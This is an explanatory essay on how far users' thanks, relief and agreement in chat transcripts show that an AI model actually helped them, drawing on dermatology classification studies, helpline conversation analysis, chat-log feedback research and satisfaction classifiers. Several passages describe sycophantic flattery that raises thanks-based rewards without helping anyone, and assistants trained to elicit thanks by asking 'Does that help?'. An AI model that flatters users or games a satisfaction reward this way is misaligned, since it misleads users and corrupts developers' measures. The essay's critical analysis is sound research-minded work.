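# Thanks, relief and agreement in chat transcripts as evidence that a user was helped

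## Satisfaction, benefit and what counts as evidence

People often end a conversation with an AI assistant by thanking it, agreeing with it or saying they feel better. Researchers and developers usually have little besides the transcript to judge whether a conversation helped the user, so many of them count these remarks as signs of success. How strong this evidence is depends on how often people also make such remarks when the conversation didn't help them.

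Suppose a user worried about a mole on her arm sends an assistant a photograph and asks whether the mole is dangerous. The assistant replies that it is harmless, she writes "thank you, such a relief", and the conversation ends. If the mole is benign, the reply was correct and spared her some worry. If it is an early melanoma, the reply was wrong and may delay treatment past the months when it works best. She would write the same words in either case, because all she knows at that moment is what the assistant told her.

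Assistants do sometimes call malignant skin lesions benign. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 100 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each called 26 of the 50 malignant lesions benign, and Grok 4 called 24 benign. Gemini 3 reported an average confidence of about 85% when it missed a cancer and 86% when it was right. Several newer models declined to classify the images. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested that model on magnified images of 460 lesions. It recognised 56.5% of the malignant ones and 55.2% of the benign ones, which is not much better than chance. Both studies tested only image classification, without users or conversations. Malignant lesions are also far rarer among the moles people ordinarily worry about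 than in a set that is half cancers, so most real reassurances will be correct. Users will thank the assistant for the false ones in the same way.

### Transcripts, graders and ratings

A transcript is the written record of one conversation between a user and an assistant, and it doesn't include what happened afterwards. A grader is a person or, more often, a language model that reads a transcript and scores it. (Software engineers also use the word for code that checks a result.) Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A tester can check the database, but someone reading the mole conversation has no way to check the mole.

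Expressed satisfaction here means any positive sentiment in the user's own messages, including thanks, relief, agreement and praise. The woman with the mole expressed two of these. An approval rating, by contrast, is a judgement the user gives outside those messages, such as a thumbs-up or a survey score. Most studies of flattery measured approval ratings, so applying their results to what users write in the chat is an inference.

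Explicit feedback and expressions of satisfaction in the chat are both scarce. Anthropic describes explicit user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to classify messages in 148,715 multi-turn conversations between real users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 found at least one satisfied message in 5,447 conversations, just under 4%, and at least one dissatisfied message in 13,582, about 9%. The nine criteria for satisfaction included gratitude, praise and a positive closing. There was no separate criterion for relief, so GPT-4 might not have counted "such a relief" without a "thank you".

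### Four kinds of benefit

Benefit means what the conversation did for the user, and that can be at least four different things.

The plainest kind of benefit is a completed task, such as a written letter or a working program. A transcript can show this when the work happens inside the conversation. For example, it may contain a translation that readers can check, or output that the user pasted from a program that now works. If the task in the mole case was to get an answer, the assistant completed it, regardless of the answer's quality.

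A second benefit is a truer belief. The transcript contains the assistant's claim and often some sign that the user accepted it, but a grader has to look elsewhere to establish whether the claim is true. A model used as a grader can check a date or a proof, but it cannot examine a mole. Giving it the photograph would not help much, since it may make the same mistakes as the model that answered. In the study by Andrei and colleagues, all three models called the same 20 malignant lesions benign.

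A better decision is another possible benefit, but the transcript shows at most an announced intention ("I'll cancel the dermatologist, then"), and people do not always do what they announce. A decision based on a true belief can also be a poor one. Given error rates like those above, cancelling an appointment on the assistant's word is a poor decision even if the mole turns out to be benign.

The last of these is later welfare, meaning how the user's life goes after the conversation. The transcript contains nothing about this, so learning about it takes a follow-up measure, an outcome recorded after the conversation, such as a test result or a well-being score some weeks later. For melanoma, almost everything at stake is later welfare. Andrei and colleagues put five-year survival near 100% for a localised tumour and at 35% once it has spread to distant organs.

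### Whether relief is itself a benefit

Some philosophers would argue that relief is itself a benefit, not only a sign of one, so a transcript that records relief records a benefit directly. Their argument depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else, and groups theories of it as hedonist, desire or objective-list.

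Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century utilitarian, valued an experience by its intensity and duration. On his view, the woman is better off from the moment she relaxes, even if the growth on her arm is cancerous. But hedonists also count later pain, and they can assess well-being at a particular time or across a whole life. A false reassurance that makes her feel better this evening makes her life as a whole much worse if the melanoma spreads. Hedonists can therefore count a sincere "such a relief" as a benefit at that moment without concluding that she is better off over her lifetime.

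Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. The woman wanted not to have cancer, and a false reassurance does not fulfill that desire. But the simplest version of the theory counts all of a person's current desires, including her desire to stop worrying, which the reassurance can fulfill. Other versions count the desires she would have if she were fully informed, and if she knew that her mole was malignant, she would hardly want an assistant to call it harmless.

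Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. If knowledge is on the list, a false belief leaves a person worse off even if it never causes them distress. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid account, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

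The best-known argument against hedonism is closely relevant to reassurance. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they valued, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they were on it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, since people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. False reassurance is a similar case on a smaller scale, because the woman feels safe when she isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on a quick reading of this thought experiment. Hedonists can grant that the intuition against plugging in is strong and argue that having it leads to more pleasure, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who care about novels and games for their own sake.

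All three theories condemn the false reassurance about the melanoma that spreads. They disagree when the user never discovers the falsehood and it does no later harm. Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak poem, is told that it is brilliant, feels proud for a week and puts it in a drawer. A hedonist can call that a good conversation. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge will say that the user lost something, and many desire theorists will add that the user wanted to write well and did not. A developer whose grader counts good feeling as benefit has sided with the hedonist in this case, perhaps without noticing.

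### The likelihood ratio

Whichever kind of benefit one has in mind, the question of evidence takes the same form. Let H be the hypothesis that the conversation helped the user and E the observation that the user said thanks. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the thanks if the hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

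posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So the fact that most helped users say thanks isn't enough to make thanks evidence of help. If 90% of helped users thank the assistant and 90% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and thanks don't change the odds that a user was helped.

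Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that conversations help 70% of users, that 30% of the helped users say thanks, and that 20% of the rest say thanks as well. Out of 1,000 conversations:

| | Thanks | No thanks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Not helped | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The ratio for thanks is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 70 to 30, about 2.33, by 1.5 gives odds of 3.5, or a probability of about 78%. This matches the 210 out of 270 in the table. The ratio for silence is 70% divided by 80%, or 0.875, which lowers the probability of help from 70% to about 67%. A grader that treated silence as failure would be wrong about 490 of the 730 silent users.

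These changes are small. Physicians use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide, in which a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease and one above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase. For thanks to reach a ratio of 10 in the example, only 3% of the unhelped users could say thank you. A "thank you" would then raise the probability that the user was helped to about 96%.

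The likelihood ratio also depends on which hypothesis the thanks are supposed to support. The woman with the mole would have written the same message whether she had been given a true reassurance or a false one, so her message has a ratio of 1 as evidence that the reassurance was true. But it has a high ratio as evidence that she felt better while typing.

### From benefit to score

A benefit leads to a good score only if the user feels helped and says so, and a grader recognizes it. These steps can fail, so a user may be helped without saying so, or say they were helped when they were not. If the assistant had told the woman to see a doctor that week, the advice might have saved her life but left her too frightened to thank anyone.

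The 30% and 20% in the example could have arisen as follows (these numbers are also invented). Among helped users, 80% feel helped, compared with 40% of unhelped users. Of those who feel helped, 35% say thanks, and 10% of those who don't feel helped also do, out of politeness. Feeling helped then has a likelihood ratio of 2, while saying thanks has a ratio of 1.5. If the grader catches 90% of the real thanks and sees thanks in 5% of the transcripts that contain none, the ratio drops to about 1.4. As long as each step depends only on the one before it, the signal can only get weaker.

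Researchers often take a user's thanks at face value. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats gratitude in a user's next message as a sign of satisfaction with the previous reply. The grading system in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) includes the user saying "Thank you" among its written reasons for a "satisfied" verdict. Both methods belong with next-message classifiers, which are models that label the user's next message as satisfied, dissatisfied or unclear.

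A grader could instead ignore the user's reaction and judge only the assistant's reply, but this is a poor guide even to what the user felt. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' scores with the scores from 1 to 5 that 90 users had given to 6,474 replies in planning tasks such as travel and recipes. Language models with general instructions reached correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A grader that also had a summary of the same user's earlier ratings reached 0.36. These low correlations help explain why developers want the user's own words. However, the users' scores were approval ratings, so the study tested how well graders predict satisfaction and did not measure benefit.

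An assistant can also make users feel helped without helping them. One way is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose that flattery raised the share of unhelped users who feel helped from 40% to 80% and changed nothing else in the example. Thanks would then be equally common among helped and unhelped users, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, while the overall rate of thanks would rise from 27% to 30%. This matters most when a developer uses the rate of thanks as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase, because the reward would rise even though no more users were helped.

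## Why users say thanks, agree or express relief

People may say thank you just to end a conversation politely, or to hide that the help was no use to them. The more often unhelped users thank an assistant anyway, the closer the likelihood ratio of thanks comes to 1.

### Thanks and the end of a conversation

Two people ending a phone call have to agree that they have finished, and saying thanks is one way to do that. Woods, Drew and Leydon (2015), in *Closing calls to a cancer helpline*, collected 350 consecutive calls to the helpline of Macmillan Cancer Support, a British charity, and studied the 99 that specialist nurses handled. They used conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe recorded talk in fine detail, including pauses and changes of pitch, to work out what each remark does. In 68% of the calls the caller began the closing, generally by expressing appreciation. In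 the rest the nurse began it, usually by offering to send a booklet. Either way, callers nearly always said at least a token thank you.

If nearly everyone says thanks, a caller's thanks alone are almost no evidence that the call helped, so Woods and colleagues looked at how callers said it. Callers who seemed satisfied strengthened their thanks as the call ended, often by mentioning what the nurse had done or how they now felt. A patient with inoperable lung cancer said "I feel better now". A woman whose father had lung cancer asked whether she could visit him, and the nurse said that he would be at no extra risk if she took the normal precautions against infection. She thanked the nurse for putting her mind at rest. Like the woman with the mole, she was reacting to what she had just heard, before she had any way to confirm it.

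In the 99 calls, no caller who seemed dissatisfied complained. One woman with breast cancer feared that a pain in her leg meant the disease had come back, and the nurse could only advise her to see her own doctor. The nurse apologised, and the caller thanked her for talking to her, but not for any help, and quickly ended the call. For contrast, the researchers quote a call to a bank in which a clerk tells a customer that she can't do what she called to do. The customer answers "Okay never mind then" and adds "thank you very much", so anyone counting thank-yous would record that call as a success.

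Woods and colleagues inferred satisfaction from the callers' words and tone, with no independent measure of it, and they say that appreciation is not definitive proof. They also didn't follow up the callers, so the study can't show that warmer thanks went with better advice. Much of the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied callers was in their tone. One dissatisfied woman said "thanks for your help" in a flat voice, and in a typed chat her words would have looked the same as a sincere thank you.

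Chatbot users have less need to offer token thanks, because they can end the conversation by closing the window without offending anyone. Chat transcripts are therefore likely to contain fewer token thanks than helpline calls.

### Agreement as a way of moving on

Agreement can also bring a topic to an end. One caller in the same study asked why doctors had offered her friend surgery before chemotherapy. As the explanation was ending, she said several times that this was probably why they had done it, then said "Okay" and "Thank you very much". Woods and colleagues interpret the repeated agreement as her way of leaving the topic. She may well have been persuaded too, but even if she wasn't, she would have needed a remark like this to move from the explanation to the goodbye.

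People sometimes express agreement they don't mean. A woman with bowel cancer summed up a nurse's advice by saying she mustn't do anything now and had to "sit here and look pretty". Taken literally, she accepted the advice, but the researchers heard irony. Her two brief thank-yous and her hurry to hang up support their interpretation.

Agreeing also takes less work than disagreeing, which usually means giving a reason and then dealing with the reply. Someone who says "right, okay" commits to very little. A user who types "makes sense" may therefore believe the assistant's claim, or may have lost interest in it.

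### Thanks in everyday life

People thank each other less often in everyday life than on the helpline. For *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) recorded video in homes and communities where people spoke eight different languages, across five continents. They studied requests for something on the spot, such as passing the salt. People fulfilled 928 of these requests, and the person who had asked expressed gratitude after only 51 of them (5.5%), even though the study counted nods and remarks such as "sweet" as gratitude.

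The rate was highest among English speakers, at 18 of 124 fulfilled requests (14.5%), and was 13.5% among Italian speakers. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional phrase for "thank you", never expressed gratitude in this way. Floyd and colleagues argue that people who live together expect small acts of help from one another and return them later, so they don't need to say thanks. People can feel gratitude without voicing it, and customs about voicing it vary, so a developer who compared the rate of thanks between users in different languages could easily be measuring differences in custom.

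These were small favours among people who mostly knew each other. Floyd and colleagues note that rates appear higher in service encounters, such as in shops. It isn't obvious which setting an assistant resembles. It provides a service, as the nurse does, but many people use it dozens of times a week for requests as small as passing the salt.

### Concealed dissatisfaction

Some people go beyond politeness and pretend that help worked. The best evidence comes from psychotherapy, which resembles chats where users talk about their troubles and then say they feel better. *Lying in psychotherapy* (Blanchard and Farber, 2015) surveyed 547 adult clients online about what they had been dishonest about in therapy. Ninety-three percent said they had lied to their therapist, and 72.6% had lied about the therapy itself or their relationship with the therapist. Pretending to like the therapist's comments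 was one of the common lies. According to SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, 29% of respondents admitted to doing this, and 29% admitted to pretending to find therapy more effective than they did.

The 93% includes everyone who admitted even one lie about any topic in the survey, which listed 58 according to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, a summary of the researchers' later book. The most common lie, which 54% admitted, was about how bad they felt. Similarly, the 29% is the share of clients who had ever pretended that therapy was working better than it was. The likelihood ratio depends instead on how often clients' statements that they felt better were false, which the survey did not measure. The respondents were also reporting on themselves from memory.

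Psychotherapy results suggest that some patients don't say so when treatment fails to help them, though it is unclear how many. *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach* cites estimates that 31–40% of patients do not benefit significantly from psychotherapy, while 3–25% report negative experiences or dissatisfaction. Even the lowest estimate of patients who don't benefit is higher than the highest estimate of those who report being unhappy. These ranges come from different studies, and some patients who didn't improve may have been sincerely content with their therapist, but their satisfaction would be just as misleading to someone who reads only the transcript.

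SimplePractice suggests that embarrassment and shame explain many of the lies clients tell their therapists, and that clients who lied about the therapy itself wanted to avoid conflict with the therapist. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, describes a video in which a girl says she always lies to her therapist "so she thinks I'm getting better". The wish to avoid conflict should be weaker with a chatbot, because the user can stop using it without an awkward meeting the following week. Shame might remain, since some people are embarrassed to type that they feel no better even when nobody will read it.

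### What users write to chatbots

Public chat logs give a partial test of whether people are as guarded with an assistant as they are with a nurse or therapist. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read the first 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and marked every remark in the other 223 that commented on the model's previous reply. There were 101 such remarks in 77 conversations:

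| What the user did | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the reply | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and corrected it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

At most 4% of the 223 conversations contained any thanks or praise, which is close to the share that Shi and colleagues found with GPT-4. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran an automatic version of the search over the whole collection and found about 15 negative remarks for every positive one. But on the hand-marked conversations, only 43% of the remarks the automatic search picked out were real feedback, and it missed 42% of those the human reader had marked.

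The ratio also depends on a broad definition of negative feedback. A user who asks for more detail may be quite happy with the first answer, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves place such requests between praise and criticism. Counting only the cases where users told the model it was wrong gives 31 criticisms to 9 positive remarks, or a little over three to one.

That is still nearly the reverse of the cancer helpline, where almost everyone gave thanks and nobody complained. Users seem quite willing to tell a model that it is wrong, and in 13 of the 31 cases they didn't soften the criticism with an explanation. So the politeness that keeps callers from complaining to a nurse carries over to chatbots weakly at best. This may not generalise far, because many people in the LMSYS collection were trying models out, the models were early ones that made many mistakes, and neither this study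 nor the next one counted emotional conversations separately. Someone who has spent an hour telling an assistant about a divorce may treat it more gently than someone checking its arithmetic.

Feedback tends to come a few messages into a conversation. In LMSYS it appeared on average at turn 3.1, in conversations that averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 turns across the whole collection. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a set of logs from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Positive feedback was rare. The sample is small, and they treat a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first reply fell short,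 so many of the messages they labelled negative are ordinary steps in work that the user and the assistant were doing together.

Users sometimes praised a model for helping with improper requests. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to positive feedback with 1,000 random ones from each collection, and the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both. They also found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored highest for quality on average, which may mean that users were praising good answers to difficult and specific requests. One therefore has to read the rest of the conversation to know whether a user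 is praising good work or trying to get something harmful out of the model.

### Users who say nothing

Most users leave no reaction. Of the million conversations in LMSYS, only 334,319 were long enough to contain one, because in the rest the user never wrote again after the first reply. Some of these users presumably got what they came for. A person who asks how many grams are in an ounce has no reason to write back, and the findings of Floyd and colleagues suggest that silence after a small favour is normal. Others will have found the reply useless and tried a search engine instead, and their transcripts end the same way.

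Users who stay also often let mistakes pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at an earlier set of conversations between people and a chatbot, from 2019. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 chatbot errors and only 11 pieces of user feedback. Even if each piece of feedback was about a different error, 37 errors drew no comment. Some users may not have noticed the errors, and others may not have cared, since little is at stake in a casual chat.

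The users who react are also not representative of all users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. Users who are dissatisfied but still hope for a better answer are therefore the most likely to write something. Only 9 of the 101 remarks in the hand-marked LMSYS conversations were positive, but that does not mean 91% of users were unhappy.

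A third group is users whom the conversation harmed later. The woman with the mole would be one of them if the mole turned out to be a melanoma. She would have no reason to go back to the conversation and complain. She might start a new one to ask about the diagnosis, but the first transcript would still end with her thanks.

### Questions that invite a yes

More users will respond if the assistant ends its reply with a question such as "Does that help?", but a yes to this question is weaker evidence that the user was helped than unprompted thanks. A user who is asked can go along with the question without having decided on their own to write, and "yes, thanks" is the quickest way to finish.

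Something like this happened on the cancer helpline. When a nurse tried to close one call, the caller, a woman with breast cancer, replied only "Alright then". The nurse continued advising her to start with her own doctor, and the caller eventually said "thanks for your help", in the flat voice mentioned earlier. Woods and colleagues describe the nurse as pursuing a response. Nothing suggests that the caller had become any happier with the advice by the time she gave her thanks.

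Asking "Is there anything else?" also prompts thanks. Woods and colleagues draw here on *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper by the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks. The question offers a chance to raise another topic, and when the other person declines, both have grounds for ending the conversation. The usual reply, "no, that's all, thanks", means that the user doesn't want to continue. A grader looking for gratitude would find it in that reply, but it is very little evidence of the quality of what came before.

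When the assistant asks whether an answer helped, a yes can be weaker evidence of help than unprompted thanks. In the earlier example, which also used invented numbers, 30% of helped users and 20% of unhelped users gave thanks unprompted, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose the assistant now asks everyone, everyone replies, and 90% of helped users and 75% of unhelped users say yes, a ratio of 1.2. If 70% of conversations help the user, a yes raises the probability of help to about 74%, while unprompted thanks raise it to about 78%.

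A "no", however, is stronger evidence than silence was in the earlier example. Only 10% of the helped users say no, compared with 25% of the unhelped, so the ratio is 0.4 and the probability of help falls from 70% to about 48%. Silence lowered it only to 67%. The call with the bank customer would have ended with her "thank you very much" if the clerk had not asked "Alright?" She replied "Not really" and said goodbye.

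There is a case for asking users whether a reply helped, provided that whoever reads the answers gives more weight to the noes than to the yeses. A developer who counts the yeses will get a higher score by adding the question to every reply, and training an assistant to obtain thanks would encourage it to ask every time.

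## How graders turn a user's reaction into a score

Developers usually have far more conversations than they can read, and few users press a thumbs button. One solution is to have a language model read the user's next message and label it as satisfied or dissatisfied. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT conversations, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports enough of the results to estimate how informative such a label is.

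### The ChatGPT classifier

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and randomly picked one user message from each. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them.

Another model, the Interaction Quality classifier, checked the user's next message in the same conversation for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the reply, and labeled the reaction Good, Bad or Unknown. In the mole case, if the sampled message were the woman's question, the classifier would presumably label her next message, "thank you, such a relief", as Good. If she had closed the window after reading the reply, there would have been no reaction to label.

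In late 2024 the classifier found about three Good messages for every Bad one, and by July 2025 it found more than four. The ratio varied a lot by topic. It was above 7 for self-expression (relationships, personal reflection, games and role play), 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for multimedia, which includes making and editing images.

ChatGPT may have been better at talking about relationships than at drawing. But users can also spot a bad picture at a glance, and a broken program often produces an error message within seconds, while bad advice about a marriage may take months to go wrong. Image requests also tend to need several rounds, and the classifier may count "make the sky darker" as dissatisfaction. A high ratio could therefore mean that the replies were good, that their faults were hard to notice, or that users on that topic ask for fewer changes.

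The overall ratio is also surprising because negative reactions outnumbered positive ones in the chat logs discussed earlier. Some of the difference may come from better models or different users, and the definitions probably matter too. OpenAI published most of its classifier prompts but not this one, so outsiders can't tell whether a Good rating requires thanks or praise, or whether a cheerful follow-up question is enough.

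### Agreement with human readers

To check the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues had three annotators label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The annotators saw the user's message, a one-sentence summary of the conversation before it, and the user's next message. The researchers then compared the classifier's answer with the label that most annotators chose.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

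κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 60% of messages Unknown, 30% Good and 10% Bad. By chance they would agree on 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46% of messages. A kappa of 0.14 would mean they agreed on about 54%, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean about 57%.

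Those are the two kappas that Chatterji and colleagues found for interaction quality. Their other classifiers did much better:

| What the labels describe | Kappa, model and annotators' most common label | Average kappa between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Conversation topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Interaction quality | 0.14 | 0.20 |

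With so few messages, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 runs from 0.01 to 0.27. The classifier also called messages Bad somewhat less often than the annotators did, though it did so more often than they did on a smaller set of 46 messages that the researchers had used to choose the model. They kept the classifier, arguing that the low kappas mainly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text alone. The annotators' own disagreement supports this, because a model has no clear answer to match when people can't agree on whether a user was satisfied.

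The annotators did not see the assistant's replies, because these tend to be long and can take an expert to evaluate. This probably made their task harder. A user who writes "try it with the second list" may be complaining that the assistant used the wrong list, or may be pleased with the first result and want another. Without the replies, the validation could only show whether the annotators and the classifier agreed about how the user sounded.

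A noisy label can still be useful for comparing large groups, because random errors tend to make groups look more alike. If the classifier confused Good with Bad in one in five cases on every topic, a true ratio of 7 would appear as about 2.6, and a true ratio of 1.7 as about 1.4. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between self-expression and multimedia.

Errors that differ by topic are a bigger worry. For example, the classifier might label a user as satisfied with the reply because the conversation is personal and warm in tone. The validation sample of 149 was too small to rule this out. Self-expression makes up only 2.4% of ChatGPT messages, so a sample with the same mix of topics would contain three or four such messages.

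### Agreement with thumbs

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users gave. They had roughly 60,000 cases in which a user rated a reply and then sent another message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of all the ratings.

After users gave OpenAI a thumbs-down on a reply, the classifier was about equally likely to label their next message Good (satisfied) or Bad (dissatisfied). Some of these users may have moved on cheerfully to something else, and the classifier may have mislabeled other messages.

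The thumbs-up result is harder to interpret because the paper describes a thumbs-up as 9.5 times more likely to be followed by a Good message without saying what the comparison is with. The same sentence compares Good with Bad after a thumbs-down, so it probably means that Good messages were 9.5 times as common as Bad ones after a thumbs-up. If it instead means that Good messages were 9.5 times as likely after a thumbs-up as after a thumbs-down, a Good message would be much stronger evidence of approval than the figures below suggest.

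On the natural reading, and leaving out Unknown messages, 9.5 out of every 10.5 labels after a thumbs-up are Good, or about 90%. After a thumbs-down the share is 50%. The likelihood ratios follow directly:

Good: 0.905 / 0.5 ≈ 1.8 in favour of a thumbs-up

Bad: 0.5 / 0.095 ≈ 5 in favour of a thumbs-down

A Bad label is therefore far more informative than a Good one. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), an earlier paper on dialogue systems, scored a reply by how likely a language model was to follow it with remarks such as "Wow!" or "That's not relevant". It similarly describes the negative remarks as generally more meaningful than the positive ones. "Wow" could be a response to almost anything, so it is less informative than a remark that names a fault, such as "that's not relevant".

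Even a Bad label leaves a lot of doubt about the user's rating, because most ratings are positive. The next table applies the two ratios to 1,000 rated replies, 86% of them with a thumbs-up. It assumes that Unknown messages are equally common after both kinds of rating.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 778 | 82 | 860 |
| Thumbs-down | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

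A Good label raises the probability of a thumbs-up from 86% to about 92%. A Bad label lowers it to about 54%, so if a developer collected Bad messages to study failures, more than half of them would follow replies that users had approved.

The Unknown messages may still indicate whether users were satisfied. Chatterji and colleagues write that they were split roughly evenly between thumbs-down and thumbs-up. If this means equal numbers, Unknown is a sign of dissatisfaction. Thumbs-down ratings were much rarer overall, so a thumbs-down would have been about six times as likely as a thumbs-up to lead to an Unknown. If it means that the same share of each kind of rating led to an Unknown, the label carries no information about the rating. Either way, a ratio of Good to Bad ignores these messages.

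The researchers acknowledge that the sample may also be unusual, because it contains only users who both rated a reply and continued the conversation. A thumbs-up measures approval rather than benefit, so the woman with the mole might well have given one before writing her thanks.

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of conversations help the user, and that among users who give a rating, 90% of those who were helped and 70% of those who weren't choose thumbs-up. If the classifier's label depends only on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a helped user might get a Good label about 86% of the time and an unhelped user about 78%, a ratio of only 1.1. A Good label would then raise the probability that the user was helped from 70% to 72%, while a Bad label would lower it to about 59%.

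### Rubrics learned from ratings

OpenAI's classifier puts each message into one of three categories. SPUR, an earlier method from Microsoft, is meant to list the specific things that satisfied and dissatisfied users do. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) tested it on conversations with Microsoft's assistant, Bing Copilot.

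SPUR starts from conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4 reads each one with its rating and lists up to three ways the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these lists into two rubrics of ten items each. Gratitude is an item in the satisfaction rubric, along with positive feedback and follow-up questions. The dissatisfaction rubric includes repetition, errors and negative feedback.

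To score a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each item is present and, if so, rates its likely effect on satisfaction from 1 to 10. The final score is the total for the satisfaction items minus the total for the dissatisfaction items. A reader can therefore see why a conversation scored well. For example, gratitude might have added eight points and repetition taken away three.

In the main test, Lin and colleagues built the rubrics from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, then tried to predict the ratings of other conversations. They scored the predictions by weighted F1, which has a maximum of 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. SPUR scored 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the rubrics. A simple statistical model trained on numerical representations of the text scored 73.3, only slightly lower than SPUR, so the rubrics' main advantage over it is that people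 can read them.

Every item in the two rubrics, including gratitude, correlated significantly with users' thumbs ratings. This is evidence that users who say thanks tend to approve of the conversation. But SPUR learns from these ratings, and Lin and colleagues tested whether it could predict more of them. If users liked a false reassurance and thanked the assistant for it, SPUR would learn to score such conversations highly, and those scores would count as correct predictions in the test.

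Scores can be inconsistent even as a guide to approval, because different methods can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues suggest that a follow-up question may show that an accurate answer has made the user curious, but the automatic search of the LMSYS conversations counted requests for something missing from a reply as negative. A user who asks "and what about children?" could therefore raise the score under one method and lower it under the other. Rubrics also transfer poorly between systems. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubrics with rubrics learned from each of three other dialogue systems, F1 rose by 9% to 21%.

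Recognising gratitude is much easier than working out whether someone was satisfied. To save the cost of running GPT-4 on every conversation, Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier to copy its decisions about whether gratitude was present. Given one conversation that GPT-4 had marked for gratitude and one that it hadn't, the classifier ranked the first higher about 97.5% of the time. They had no human labels for this test, but words of thanks are fairly easy to find. The low kappas in the ChatGPT study came from the harder task of judging what the user's message implied about the reply.

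Lin and colleagues ran this classifier and a similar one for negative feedback on a week of Copilot conversations. Feedback given through thumbs was positive more often than feedback given in messages, so a developer who reads only the messages will think users are less satisfied than one who counts only thumbs. Both will miss the users who gave no feedback.

### Sentiment and word choice

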